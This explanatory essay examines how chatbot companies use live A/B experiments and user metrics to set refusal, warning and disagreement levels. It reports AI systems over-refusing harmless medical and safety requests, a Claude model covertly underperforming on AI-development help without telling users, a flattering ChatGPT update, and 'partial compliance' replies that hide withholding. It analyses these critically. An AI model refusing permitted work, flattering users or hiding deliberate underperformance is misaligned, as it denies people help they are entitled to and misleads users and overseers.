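# Using live user experiments to decide how cautious an AI model should be

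## How live experiments on chatbot users work and which safety settings they can decide

In a live experiment, usually called an A/B test, a company randomly gives real users different versions of a product and measures what they do. Websites have long tested page layouts and search rankings this way. Chatbot companies also test the language model itself. Some users talk to the current model and others to its possible replacement, and the company compares how often each group comes back and how highly it rates the answers. A new model usually differs from the old one in many ways at once, including how readily it refuses a request, adds a warning or contradicts the user. A company that only wants to find the more useful model can therefore end up using the same measurements to decide how cautious the model is.

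### Random assignment, arms and lift

The company randomly assigns each user to a group, called an arm. The control arm keeps the current version of the model, and the test arm gets the new one. With enough users, both arms will have about the same mix of students, programmers and people in a crisis, so a difference in behaviour too large for chance to explain must come from the model. If users could choose their own version, the company could not separate the effect of the new model from the habits of people who like new things.

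Suppose each arm has 10,000 users, and the new model refuses fewer questions about medicines. Over the next week 4,000 people in the control arm come back (40%), against 4,200 in the test arm (42%). The lift is the percentage by which a metric is higher in the test arm than in the control arm:

lift = 100 × (42 / 40 − 1) = 5%

A different sample of users would have given a slightly different figure, so analysts add a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true lift in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Here it runs from roughly 1.6% to 8.6%. Because the interval excludes zero, most teams would conclude that the new model brought more people back. With the same percentages but 1,000 users in each arm, the interval would run from about −5.5% to +16.6%, and the team could not tell a gain from a loss.

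Even the tighter interval doesn't show why people returned. The arms used different models, so the cause may have been fewer refusals, a warmer tone or faster replies. A second experiment that changed only the refusals would show whether they affected how many people returned, but not whether the extra answers about medicines were safe to give.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta ran such tests on the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each arm typically received 10% of traffic, which balanced engineering speed, risk and statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect). The team measured the results over one week and reported the lift for every model update and every promising change to the training recipe.

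### What the metrics record

Engagement metrics measure use, and satisfaction metrics measure expressed approval. Meta's two main metrics both measured engagement. "Engagement breadth" was the share of periods in the week in which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the arm. "Engagement depth" was the total use in an arm divided by the number of people who had used the product at least once.

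Depth can rise because light users leave, which matters when testing how cautious a model should be. For example, three users who send 2, 10 and 12 messages in a week average 8. If a new version drives the first user away, the average among those who remain is 11, an increase of 37.5%, although nobody wrote more. Breadth would fall in the same test, which is a good reason to report the two together, as Meta did.

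OpenAI has described a different mix of measures. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its post-mortem on an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, lists thumbs up and thumbs down, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) adds that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for, and that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

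| Metric | Kind | What it records | Who reports using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | Engagement | Whether a user comes back within a day, week or month | OpenAI |
| Breadth | Engagement | The share of periods with any use, averaged over all users in the arm | Nie and colleagues |
| Depth | Engagement | The amount of use per person, among people who used the product at all | Nie and colleagues |
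| Continuation | Engagement | Whether the user writes again within ten minutes of a reply | Nie and colleagues, in training |
| Thumbs up or down | Satisfaction | A tap on one reply, from users who choose to tap | OpenAI; Nie and colleagues, in training |
| Side-by-side choice | Satisfaction | Which of two answers a user picks | OpenAI |

Public statements from 2026 only partly explain what companies measure in these experiments. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists the principle "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", which rules out one engagement metric but not return visits. A March 2026 update to *Pagsubok ng mga ad sa ChatGPT*, the Filipino edition of OpenAI's page on advertising tests, reports no effect on "consumer trust metrics" and few dismissals of ads, but does not define trust. OpenAI appears never to have published how much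 weight each metric carries in a launch decision, or how large an increase it looks for. Meta's account describes its measures far more exactly, but it covers companion characters, not the company's general assistant. Anthropic and Google appear to have published nothing comparable about what they measure when they test chatbot models on live users.

### Caution settings

A caution setting is any choice that fixes how readily a model refuses, warns, disagrees, redirects someone to help or ends a conversation. Some settings are numbers, such as the threshold of a safety filter, which is often a second, smaller model that scores each message for the likelihood of harm and blocks those scoring above the threshold. If 10,000 messages include 100 harmful ones, a threshold of 0.5 might block 90 of those and 300 harmless messages, while a threshold of 0.8 might block 70 harmful and 50 harmless ones.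 Raising the threshold would then prevent 250 false refusals (refusals of requests the model should have answered) but let 20 more harmful requests through. In a live experiment both changes can look like improvements, because the users who sent those 20 harmful requests also got what they asked for.

Other settings are set during the model's training, such as how it treats requests with both harmless and harmful uses, like a question about how a piece of malicious software works. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained its September 2026 model so that it can refuse a broader range of these requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes stricter thresholds for users the company believes to be under 18, in areas such as eating disorders and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

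Another safety setting governs when a model replying to someone in distress keeps talking and when it points them towards a crisis line or a doctor. OpenAI changed these replies in October 2025 with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65–80% as a result. How readily the model disagrees with users is also a setting. A model that tells a user that their business plan is sound, or that their anger at a friend is justified, has in effect a low setting for disagreement. Sycophancy is the extreme case, in which the model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of truth or their interests. The mildest safety setting is probably the reminder to take a break, which OpenAI introduced for long sessions in August 2025.

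A better model can be both safer and more useful. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones. But with any given model and filter, a company still has to choose a threshold, and that choice trades safety against usefulness.

### OpenAI's stages of review

The May 2025 post-mortem is also an unusually full public account of where live experiments sit in a launch. OpenAI described the following checks.

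Offline evaluations run the candidate model on fixed sets of prompts, with no users involved, to score its mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for usefulness and did not describe low scores as grounds for stopping a launch. Experienced model designers also did spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks". They talked to the model at length and judged whether it behaved as the company intended, but any doubts they raised were advisory.

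OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user and answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. For its most capable models, OpenAI also tested for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and used red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. It also measured hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release.

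OpenAI ran the small A/B test last, once it believed the candidate model was good and had run its safety checks. Formally, then, users' reactions helped decide only what the safety evaluations didn't cover. That included sycophancy, which had no launch evaluation of its own. In April 2025, OpenAI released the flattering update based on users' reactions, even though some expert testers were uneasy about it.

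OpenAI then promised to count hallucination, deception, reliability and personality among the reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases. Volunteers can give fuller comments than a thumbs-up, though they are not a random sample. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, a 2026 model, OpenAI piloted a further check that used past conversations, stripped of identifying details, to estimate how often safety-relevant behaviour would occur in ordinary traffic. This gives a company some of the realism of a live experiment before any user tries the new model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short of the company's bar for safety.

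Live testing has meanwhile become a core part of OpenAI. In September 2025, the company announced that it was buying Statsig, whose software runs A/B tests and "feature flags", switches that turn a feature on for chosen users only (*Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, 2025). OpenAI was already a customer and said the platform had been central to how it shipped products. The price was $1.1 billion in stock, according to *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications* (Crouse, 2025). Raji, Statsig's founder, took charge of product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

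### Three routes from user data to a caution setting

Live experiments most visibly shape a model's behaviour through the launch gate, a check that a model version must pass before all users receive it. The company tests a candidate on a small group of users and releases it if the results are acceptable. Each test yields little more than a yes or a no, so a single gate has little effect on any one behaviour. But if versions that warn less keep winning by a small margin, a company that runs dozens of tests will drift towards fewer warnings without anyone having decided on it.

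User data can also enter training as a reward signal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to those scores. At Meta, Nie and colleagues used user data less directly. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs up, and used the predictions to help rank candidate replies for the training set. Training on user approval in these ways affects how the model replies in general, including refusals and disagreements that nobody set out to change. It also shapes the model in much finer detail than a yes-or-no decision on a finished version does.

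The third route is direct tuning, in which the company leaves the model unchanged and adjusts one setting, such as a filter threshold, in response to what users do. When OpenAI introduced break reminders, it said it would keep adjusting when and how they appear so that they feel natural and helpful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) mentions monitoring after launch and further adjusting safeguards based on online performance. In neither statement does OpenAI specify which data would lead it to tighten or loosen a setting. A company would tend to tighten a setting after reports of harm and loosen it after complaints or falling return rates. One advantage of direct tuning over the other routes is that the company knows which setting it changed.

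### Finding faults, choosing among safe versions, and deciding what is safe

The same experiment can serve different purposes, the least controversial of which is finding faults. TechInformed reports that OpenAI cut "unnecessary refusals" in GPT-5.3 Instant after feedback that the previous model sometimes declined safe requests or opened with long caveats. A company can use such complaints to find refusals worth reviewing. Staff can then decide whether the model should have answered by checking the requests against a written policy, which remains the standard.

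A company can also use a live experiment to choose among versions that it has already judged safe. This is Meta's stated procedure. Nie and colleagues write that only models that passed both automated evaluation and a red-team review went into production. If two versions pass the same checks and users prefer one, the company has little reason not to release that one. How safe this is depends on what the checks cover, as the gap in coverage of sycophancy showed.

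The contested use is to let the experiment decide what counts as safe enough. A company tests two versions of a model that differ in how often they warn or refuse, and chooses the one that scores better on measures of user behaviour. It either has no independent standard for how often the model should warn or refuse, or ignores the one it has.

Some recent launches come close to being examples of this. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reported worse offline results on self-harm than the previous model's, but also reported that a review of "online experimentation" had found no increase in undesirable responses. The pattern recurred in August with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found a statistically significant decline on its self-harm evaluation, which simulates long conversations with difficult users, but saw no corresponding rise in undesirable responses in the live experiment.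 It released the model and promised to investigate the disparity.

OpenAI counted bad replies in those experiments, which is much better evidence about safety than thumbs ratings or return visits. The offline tests also consist of deliberately hard cases, so a decline on them may not appear in ordinary traffic. But the company reported the live finding in a single sentence, without the number of users or the smallest increase the experiment could have detected. It also did not explain how much the finding influenced the decision to release. If the finding outweighed the failed comparison, a live experiment helped set the limit on risk.

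## The argument for letting users' behaviour set the level of caution

A company that lets a live experiment set the limit on risk needs a reason to trust its users' reactions over its own judgement. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. People's behaviour and ratings in a live experiment show what they want.
2. What people want is a good guide to what is good for them.
3. The effects on test users during the experiment stand for all the effects that matter.
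4. The company may rightly experiment on its users in this way.

Therefore, the version with the best user metrics has the right level of caution.

Premises 1 and 2 allow the company to infer from a number, such as a 5% increase in return visits, that the new model is better for the people who used it. Premise 3 extends that claim to people outside the experiment and to effects that appear after it ends. Premise 4 concerns the method, because running an experiment could be wrong even if it gave the right answer.

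The argument allows for users being wrong sometimes. Their reactions only need to be a better guide to the right level of caution than the alternatives, which in practice are offline tests and the opinions of staff and experts. In this form the argument is hard to dismiss, because those alternatives have a mixed record.

### The cost of false refusals

A company that refuses whenever it is in doubt can make its model much less useful. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) put eight sets of medical questions to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. The model refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It also refused 1,115 of 1,122 requests (99.4%) to suggest diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, and a plainer prompt got answers to only 104 of those.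 Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused almost nothing in either set.

The difficulty of the questions doesn't explain Fable 5's refusals on MedQA. Fable 5 refused or incorrectly answered 258 questions, and all three other models answered 215 of them correctly. When Fable 5 answered, it was right 96.6% of the time.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected complaints when it launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. It chose this filter because misuse of the model for something like a biological weapon could be catastrophic, and a more precise filter would have taken weeks or months longer. In August it replaced the filter, and the number of biology queries that its products passed to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Frustrated users had therefore been right about most of the blocks. But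 Anthropic set the new boundary by rewriting the filter's rules with advice from experts and retraining it, rather than by watching which filter users preferred, and it continued to block questions about virology and toxicology.

False refusals can also get in the way of safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which models had to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to examine 37 of 100 harmless sequences and 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins. Both kinds of refusal were mistakes because the task was to spot toxins.

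Live experiments are good at exposing false refusals, because people who can't get help with things such as their lab results tend to complain or leave. At Meta, false refusals fell during the live testing that Nie and colleagues describe.

### Misjudgements by staff and offline tests

Developers disagree about how much caution is right, so they can't all have found the right level. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about designing proteins. The most permissive models refused fewer than 1% of them and the most cautious refused about 95%.

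The refusal rate alone doesn't show who came closest to the right level of caution, because it doesn't reflect which requests a model refuses. Weidener and colleagues took each model's refusal rate on prompts about the most dangerous pathogens and toxins and subtracted its rate on harmless prompts, so a model would score zero if it refused 95% of each. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score (0.79), although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions because it refused more harmless prompts without catching more of the dangerous ones. The measure still depends on someone's judgement, because the "dangerous" prompts also described legitimate research.

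Staff can also misjudge what users will accept. Anthropic said in its documentation for Fable 5 that the model would give less effective help with developing frontier AI models, and would not tell users that it was doing so. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within days Anthropic promised to make the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", the company said in a statement (quoted in Willison, 2026). But a live experiment might well have missed this mistake. People in the test arm would have seen only somewhat worse answers without being told why, while the outcry came from people who had learned about the policy.

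Offline tests often don't examine the product that people use. Researchers usually reach a model through its API, the interface for software developers, and Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that companies' chat websites moderate content more strictly than their APIs do. Fable 5's API also handled refusals differently from the product Anthropic describes, in which users get an answer from a weaker model. No other model answered after any of the 1,945 refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues logged through the API. A live experiment avoids this problem because it measures the product itself.

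### Adults' right to choose

Even if staff knew what was good for users, they might have no right to decide for them. Adults are allowed to take risks with their own lives, and many people accept John Stuart Mill's principle that someone should be forced to act differently only to prevent harm to others. On this view, a model that won't discuss a week-long fast with a healthy adult, or adds a warning to every reply, treats that adult like a child. If people keep returning to the version with fewer warnings, the company should respect their choice.

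This is probably the best moral argument for letting users set the level of caution, but it covers only requests whose risks fall on the person asking, and a refusal restricts that person much less than force would, because they can look elsewhere. The option to look elsewhere matters less if most people get their information from a few chatbots.

A more basic difficulty is that a live experiment doesn't let users choose. If 60% of users prefer fewer warnings and 40% want to keep them, the company releases the version with fewer warnings, and the 40% lose warnings they wanted. Nobody in either group knew the experiment would decide whether the warnings stayed. Respect for autonomy is a better argument for a setting that each adult can see and change than for a live experiment. Such a setting could also come closer to a person's reflective preference, meaning what they would endorse after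 calm, informed consideration.

### How people react to refusals

The largest study of reactions to refusals, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest, with 88% accuracy. The study separates ethical refusals, in which the model declines because of harm, law or morality, from technical refusals, in which it says it lacks an ability or some information, such as today's gold price.

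Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons and lost 33%. Technical refusals won 16%, and ethical refusals won 8% and lost 51%. Against an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won 4% of the time. After adjusting for the models and the length and wording of the answers, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21.

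Neither kind of refusal gives the user an answer, so the gap suggests that people also dislike being judged. The data can't confirm this, because voters don't give reasons and people who trigger ethical refusals ask different questions from people who want the gold price. Presentation matters, though. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation longer had a win rate nine points higher. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reviews other user studies and reports that people generally prefer refusals that offer explanations and alternatives.

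Much of the dislike was probably deserved. OpenAI's automatic moderation tool found nothing wrong with 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, many of which were light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and Chatbot Arena's volunteers may not resemble ordinary users. But *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classified 3,200 responses, found that most models still use the style the volunteers disliked, justifying their refusals on ethical grounds.

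A companion paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), had two AI models judge the same pairs of answers. Developers often use such judges in offline tests because they are cheaper than people. Ethical refusals won 31% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama 3 70B did, compared with 8% when users did. The gap is partly because the AI judges declared far fewer ties. Excluding ties, ethical refusals won about 38% with GPT-4o, 32% with Llama and 14% with users, still a large gap. GPT-4o penalised technical refusals about as heavily as users did, so it seems to have been lenient towards moral reasons in particular. An offline test with a judge like this would understate how much refusals annoy people. Pasch takes no position on whether the users or the AI judges are right.

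Chatbot Arena didn't assign refusals at random. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a controlled study in which 480 Americans rated eight responses each. Every participant received neutral questions together with a motive to imagine. For example, someone asking how to recover deleted messages from a phone was either helping a relative or trying to expose another person's private conversations. The model then gave a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal:

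- a direct refusal with no reason
- an explained refusal
- a redirection to a safer topic
- "partial compliance", which offers general information and leaves out the useful details

The table gives the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, that follow from the paper's regression.

| Response | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.49 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
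| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.28 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.24 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Partial compliance reduced satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Zheng and colleagues recommend it for that reason, and add that it acknowledges users' autonomy. The claim about autonomy is doubtful, because the replies were designed to be vague, appear cooperative and never admit to withholding anything. Yet participants rated them slightly more transparent than the refusals that gave a reason. A company that followed these ratings would learn to hide its refusals, which is close to what angered users about Fable 5 once they found out.

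### Safe completions

OpenAI has had some success with a more open way of giving partial help. Its older models learned either to answer a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend, so users could easily steer them by changing the wording. The reasoning model o3, from 2025, gave exact currents and components for igniting fireworks from a distance when the question sounded technical, but refused a blunter request for the same information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, which assesses the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. When asked the technical version of the question, GPT-5 said that it wouldn't give the numbers, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template for the user to fill in.

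During reinforcement learning, one model scores each answer for safety (s) and another for helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving it a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while general guidance with safe alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favours the guidance. Responses with minor violations lose only part of the safety score, so the penalty grows with the severity of the harm.

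To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise matching models, one with safe completions and the other with refusals. Outside reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's more helpful in 30%. However, on openly malicious requests of this kind, OpenAI's automatic grader rated slightly more of the safe-completion model's answers as unsafe, although these were probably less severe.

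These results are good evidence that some apparent conflicts between safety and usefulness come from badly designed refusals. If a company tests only a model that refuses bluntly against one that answers everything, users may choose the one that answers everything, even when a third model would have been safer than that one and more pleasant than the blunt one. However, the reviewers had not asked the questions themselves, and OpenAI had told them to weigh helpfulness against the risk of harm. A user who wants the ignition current still doesn't get it, and in Zheng and colleagues' study even partial compliance scored 1.4 points below a full answer for satisfaction. A live experiment would therefore probably still favour the model that gives the numbers.

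### Why people dislike correct refusals too

People dislike a mistaken refusal because they needed the answer, and they have the same reason to dislike a correct one. On Chatbot Arena, ethical refusals won 7% of comparisons and lost 55% when the moderation tool had found nothing wrong with the prompt. When the tool had flagged the prompt, they won 11% and lost 43%. Users were somewhat more forgiving of these better-justified refusals, but the refusals still lost about four times as often as they won.

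The controlled study shows a similar pattern. Average satisfaction fell from about 5.7 for a full answer to 1.7 for a direct refusal when the motive was harmless, and from about 5.4 to 2.4 when it was harmful. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people with a harmful motive minded more, but they rely on individual coefficients from a regression with overlapping variables, where only sums of coefficients, such as the figures above, can be interpreted. The participants were also playing a role, so they may have minded a refusal less than someone with a real plan would.

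Participants' moral judgements showed the same pattern. The kind of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found it, and the motive explained 0.04%. Asking users whether a refusal was appropriate may therefore reveal little more than whether they got what they asked for.

One user might ask how to recover deleted messages from their own phone, and another might ask how to read a partner's deleted messages without the partner noticing. The model should help the first user and refuse the second. If it refuses both, both users may tap thumbs down and leave, and the company's data will record both refusals as the same kind of failure.

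Now suppose that each arm of an experiment contains 1,000 people with the first request and 100 with the second. Within a week, 60% of the people who get an answer return, compared with 50% of those who get a refusal. If the model refuses everyone, 550 people return. If it answers only the harmless request, 650 return, a lift of 18.2%, and if it answers everyone, 660 return, a lift of 20%. With a hundred times as many users, the company could reliably detect the difference between the last two models, and it would wrongly release the one that answers everyone.

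Most of that 20% lift is a real improvement, because 100 of the 110 additional people who returned had a harmless question. The other ten came back because the model helped them spy on someone. Neither return visits nor thumbs ratings can distinguish the two groups.

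## What people do, what they say and what they want on reflection

A return visit can be hard to interpret even when nobody else is at risk. People come back to a chatbot because it solved their problem, because they have nobody else to talk to, or because opening it has become a habit. For the argument to work, the visit has to show what the person wants (premise 1), and what they want has to be a good guide to what is good for them (premise 2). Both premises probably hold for most visits, but the metric counts the visits where one fails in the same way as the rest.

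### Three kinds of preference, and welfare

A revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from what a person does. The idea comes from economics. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that it is appealing because an analyst can use choices alone to work out what someone prefers and even measure how much they prefer it. A company that treats a 5% increase in return visits as proof of a better chatbot is relying on revealed preference.

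A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. A thumbs-up is a narrow stated preference because it concerns a single reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about the people who compare answers to train language models. They judge how well an answer follows the instructions or how helpful it is, not whether it is good for the user's life as a whole.

Reflective preferences, the ones people would endorse after calm and informed thought, have a close equivalent in philosophy called informed preferences. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defines these as preferences people can form from accurate information and considered judgement. Ideal preferences are the ones people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Since nobody has ever had ideal preferences, a chatbot company can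 only hope to learn about informed ones.

Welfare is different from preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines welfare as what is ultimately good for a person and divides theories of it into three groups. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Premise 2 is therefore easier to accept on some theories than on others.

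The differences matter most in cases like the following.

A student pastes a calculus problem into a chatbot late at night. One version gives the solution, and another gives a hint and asks for the next step. The student prefers the solution, taps thumbs up and returns the next day with another problem. When asked at a calmer moment, the same student may say they want to learn calculus. What they would want on reflection depends on facts the company doesn't have. A future engineer would probably choose the hints, while someone who only has to pass a compulsory course might reasonably choose the solution.

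A person in a manic episode plans to spend their savings on a business idea that came to them overnight. They talk to the chatbot for hours and give high ratings to every reply that agrees with them. A survey wouldn't help, because during the episode they would also say that they want agreement. Their reflective preference is still easier to guess than the student's, because people often regret what they did during an episode, and some write down in advance how they want others to treat them if they have another.

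A lonely user might talk to the chatbot every evening, say they are glad of it, and still be glad after careful reflection. All three kinds of preference agree, so a desire theorist would probably conclude that the chatbot is good for this user. For someone who counts friendship as a good in itself, the answer depends on what the evenings replaced. The chatbot may be a pure gain if the user would otherwise have watched television alone, but if they would eventually have called a friend, it may have made their life worse even though it never frustrated any of their preferences.

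### A model of an impulsive and a reflective self

The student's late-night choice resembles a conflict that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model mathematically for media feeds in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a feed to a party where a guest absent-mindedly eats most of a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. Like the host, the company in the model means well. It wants only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

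The user looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos, and has two selves:

1. While the reflective self is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere, which costs 1. The net gain is v − 1.
2. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items bring it nothing and still cost 1 each.
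3. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p. If it does, the user goes on without making a decision. If it doesn't, the reflective self takes over and leaves if it has had enough.
4. Before each session, the reflective self decides whether to visit at all. It knows how visits turn out on average and stays away if it expects to lose by them.

The useful part of a session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, which is five items when q is 0.8. The user then overruns by p/(1 − p) items on average, which is one item when p is 0.5. Adding up the two parts gives

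expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

These formulas apply unless the expected welfare is negative, in which case the user doesn't visit and both figures are zero. The table compares the current version of a product with four possible replacements.

| Version | v | q | p | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
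| More tempting | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Useful for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Drawn out | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 3 |
| Still more tempting | 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A live experiment would show the same 50% lift in session length for the middle three versions. With the tempting version, people get the same five useful items and then continue for four more instead of one. The version that is useful for longer gives them eight useful items. The drawn-out version also holds their interest for eight items, but each is worth less, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging version isn't the best one for users, it is either more tempting than the best one or, like the drawn-out version, holds people's interest for longer with less valuable items.

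More detailed data on session lengths wouldn't necessarily help, because swapping p and q changes neither the result of the session-length formula nor the distribution of lengths. A product with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 therefore produces the same mix of short and long sessions as one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8. But if v is 4, a session is worth 14 to the user with the first product and 2 with the second.

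In the last row of the table, a visit would leave the user worse off by about 0.67, so the user quits. With these values of v and q, the turning point is p = 5/6. Just below it, sessions reach ten items, the longest the company can get by raising p, but are worth almost nothing to the user. A company that tracked only session length would see sessions lengthen steadily as it raised p, until its users quit.

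More tempting items can benefit users if they are also better items. Suppose q stays at 0.8 but v rises along with p, so that v = 2 + p. Welfare is then 5 when p is zero and peaks at about 6.5 when p is about 0.55, where sessions average 6.2 items. If the company keeps raising p to lengthen sessions, they can reach 14.5 items, but by then welfare has fallen to zero. Session length is therefore a good guide to welfare only until p reaches about 0.55.

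This is all theory, and Kleinberg and colleagues simply assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Chatbot companies could also defend themselves by arguing that return visits are a better metric than session length, since in the model the reflective self decides whether to visit. But a user whose visits are worth 1 returns just as reliably as one whose visits are worth 7, so return visits can stay level while welfare falls. Because people have different alternatives to the product, some would leave before others, and a company that tracked breadth alongside depth, as Meta did, could spot the problem. Real users also take time to learn how their visits turn out. During a one-week experiment, people in the last row's situation might still be having sessions of almost eleven items.

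### Temptation and lasting interest in a chatbot

Unlike a feed, a chatbot requires the user to write each message, which gives the reflective self a chance to stop. Designers can weaken that protection by suggesting follow-up questions. In an extension of the model, Kleinberg and colleagues let the user choose among several items and assume that a preview of any one can trigger the impulsive self. If a chatbot shows three suggested questions, each with a 30% chance of tempting the user, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

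Other features that probably raise p are praise, expressions of affection, notifications, and replies that end by hinting at something the chatbot hasn't yet revealed. Features that probably raise q include accurate answers that let the user move on to the next part of a task, and a memory of the user's project, so they needn't explain it again. Some features could do either. For example, an offer to check a new medicine against the user's existing ones may be the most useful sentence in the conversation, while a routine question about how the user feels may only prolong it.

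Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item with little value and little temptation, which returns control to the user's reflective self. If many users leave as soon as they see one, that is evidence that impulse was keeping them there. A cautious model's warning, or its suggestion to talk to a doctor, may work the same way. A live experiment would count these departures as a loss, so the version without the interruption would look better. But false refusals also make people leave, because they lower the product's value, and the company can't distinguish the two causes by counting departures.

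A company can learn more by asking users how long they had meant to stay. In the table, users of the tempting version want five items and consume nine, while users of the version that is useful for longer want eight and consume nine, and a survey could reveal that difference. The company could also ask people to rate their sessions. According to the model, if p is greater than q, longer sessions are worth less past a certain length, and if q is greater they are worth more. The student might well admit to having wanted less, but the person in a manic episode would insist that they wanted every minute.

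### Users who try to steer the product

People who know their own weaknesses could try to train the product to stop exploiting them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how hard this is when an algorithm adapts to each user to maximise engagement. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to accept an item, and their impulsive self decides how long to spend on it. Everyone spends longer on tempting items, but some users benefit more from less tempting ones. The algorithm guesses which kind of user each person is from what they accept and decline.

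To get the better items, the user has to decline the tempting ones often enough that offering them no longer pays. If a tempting item holds the user twice as long, they must accept it less than half the time, and each time they decline they give up whatever they would have got out of it. When enough other people like the tempting items for the algorithm to offer them by default, the effort is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead:

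number of future interactions the user considers > b/(b − a)

Here b is the value of a better item and a that of a tempting one. If b is 10 and a is 8, the user has to look more than five interactions ahead. If a is 9, the user has to look more than ten ahead. Users who look less far ahead accept everything, and the algorithm keeps giving them what it would have given them anyway.

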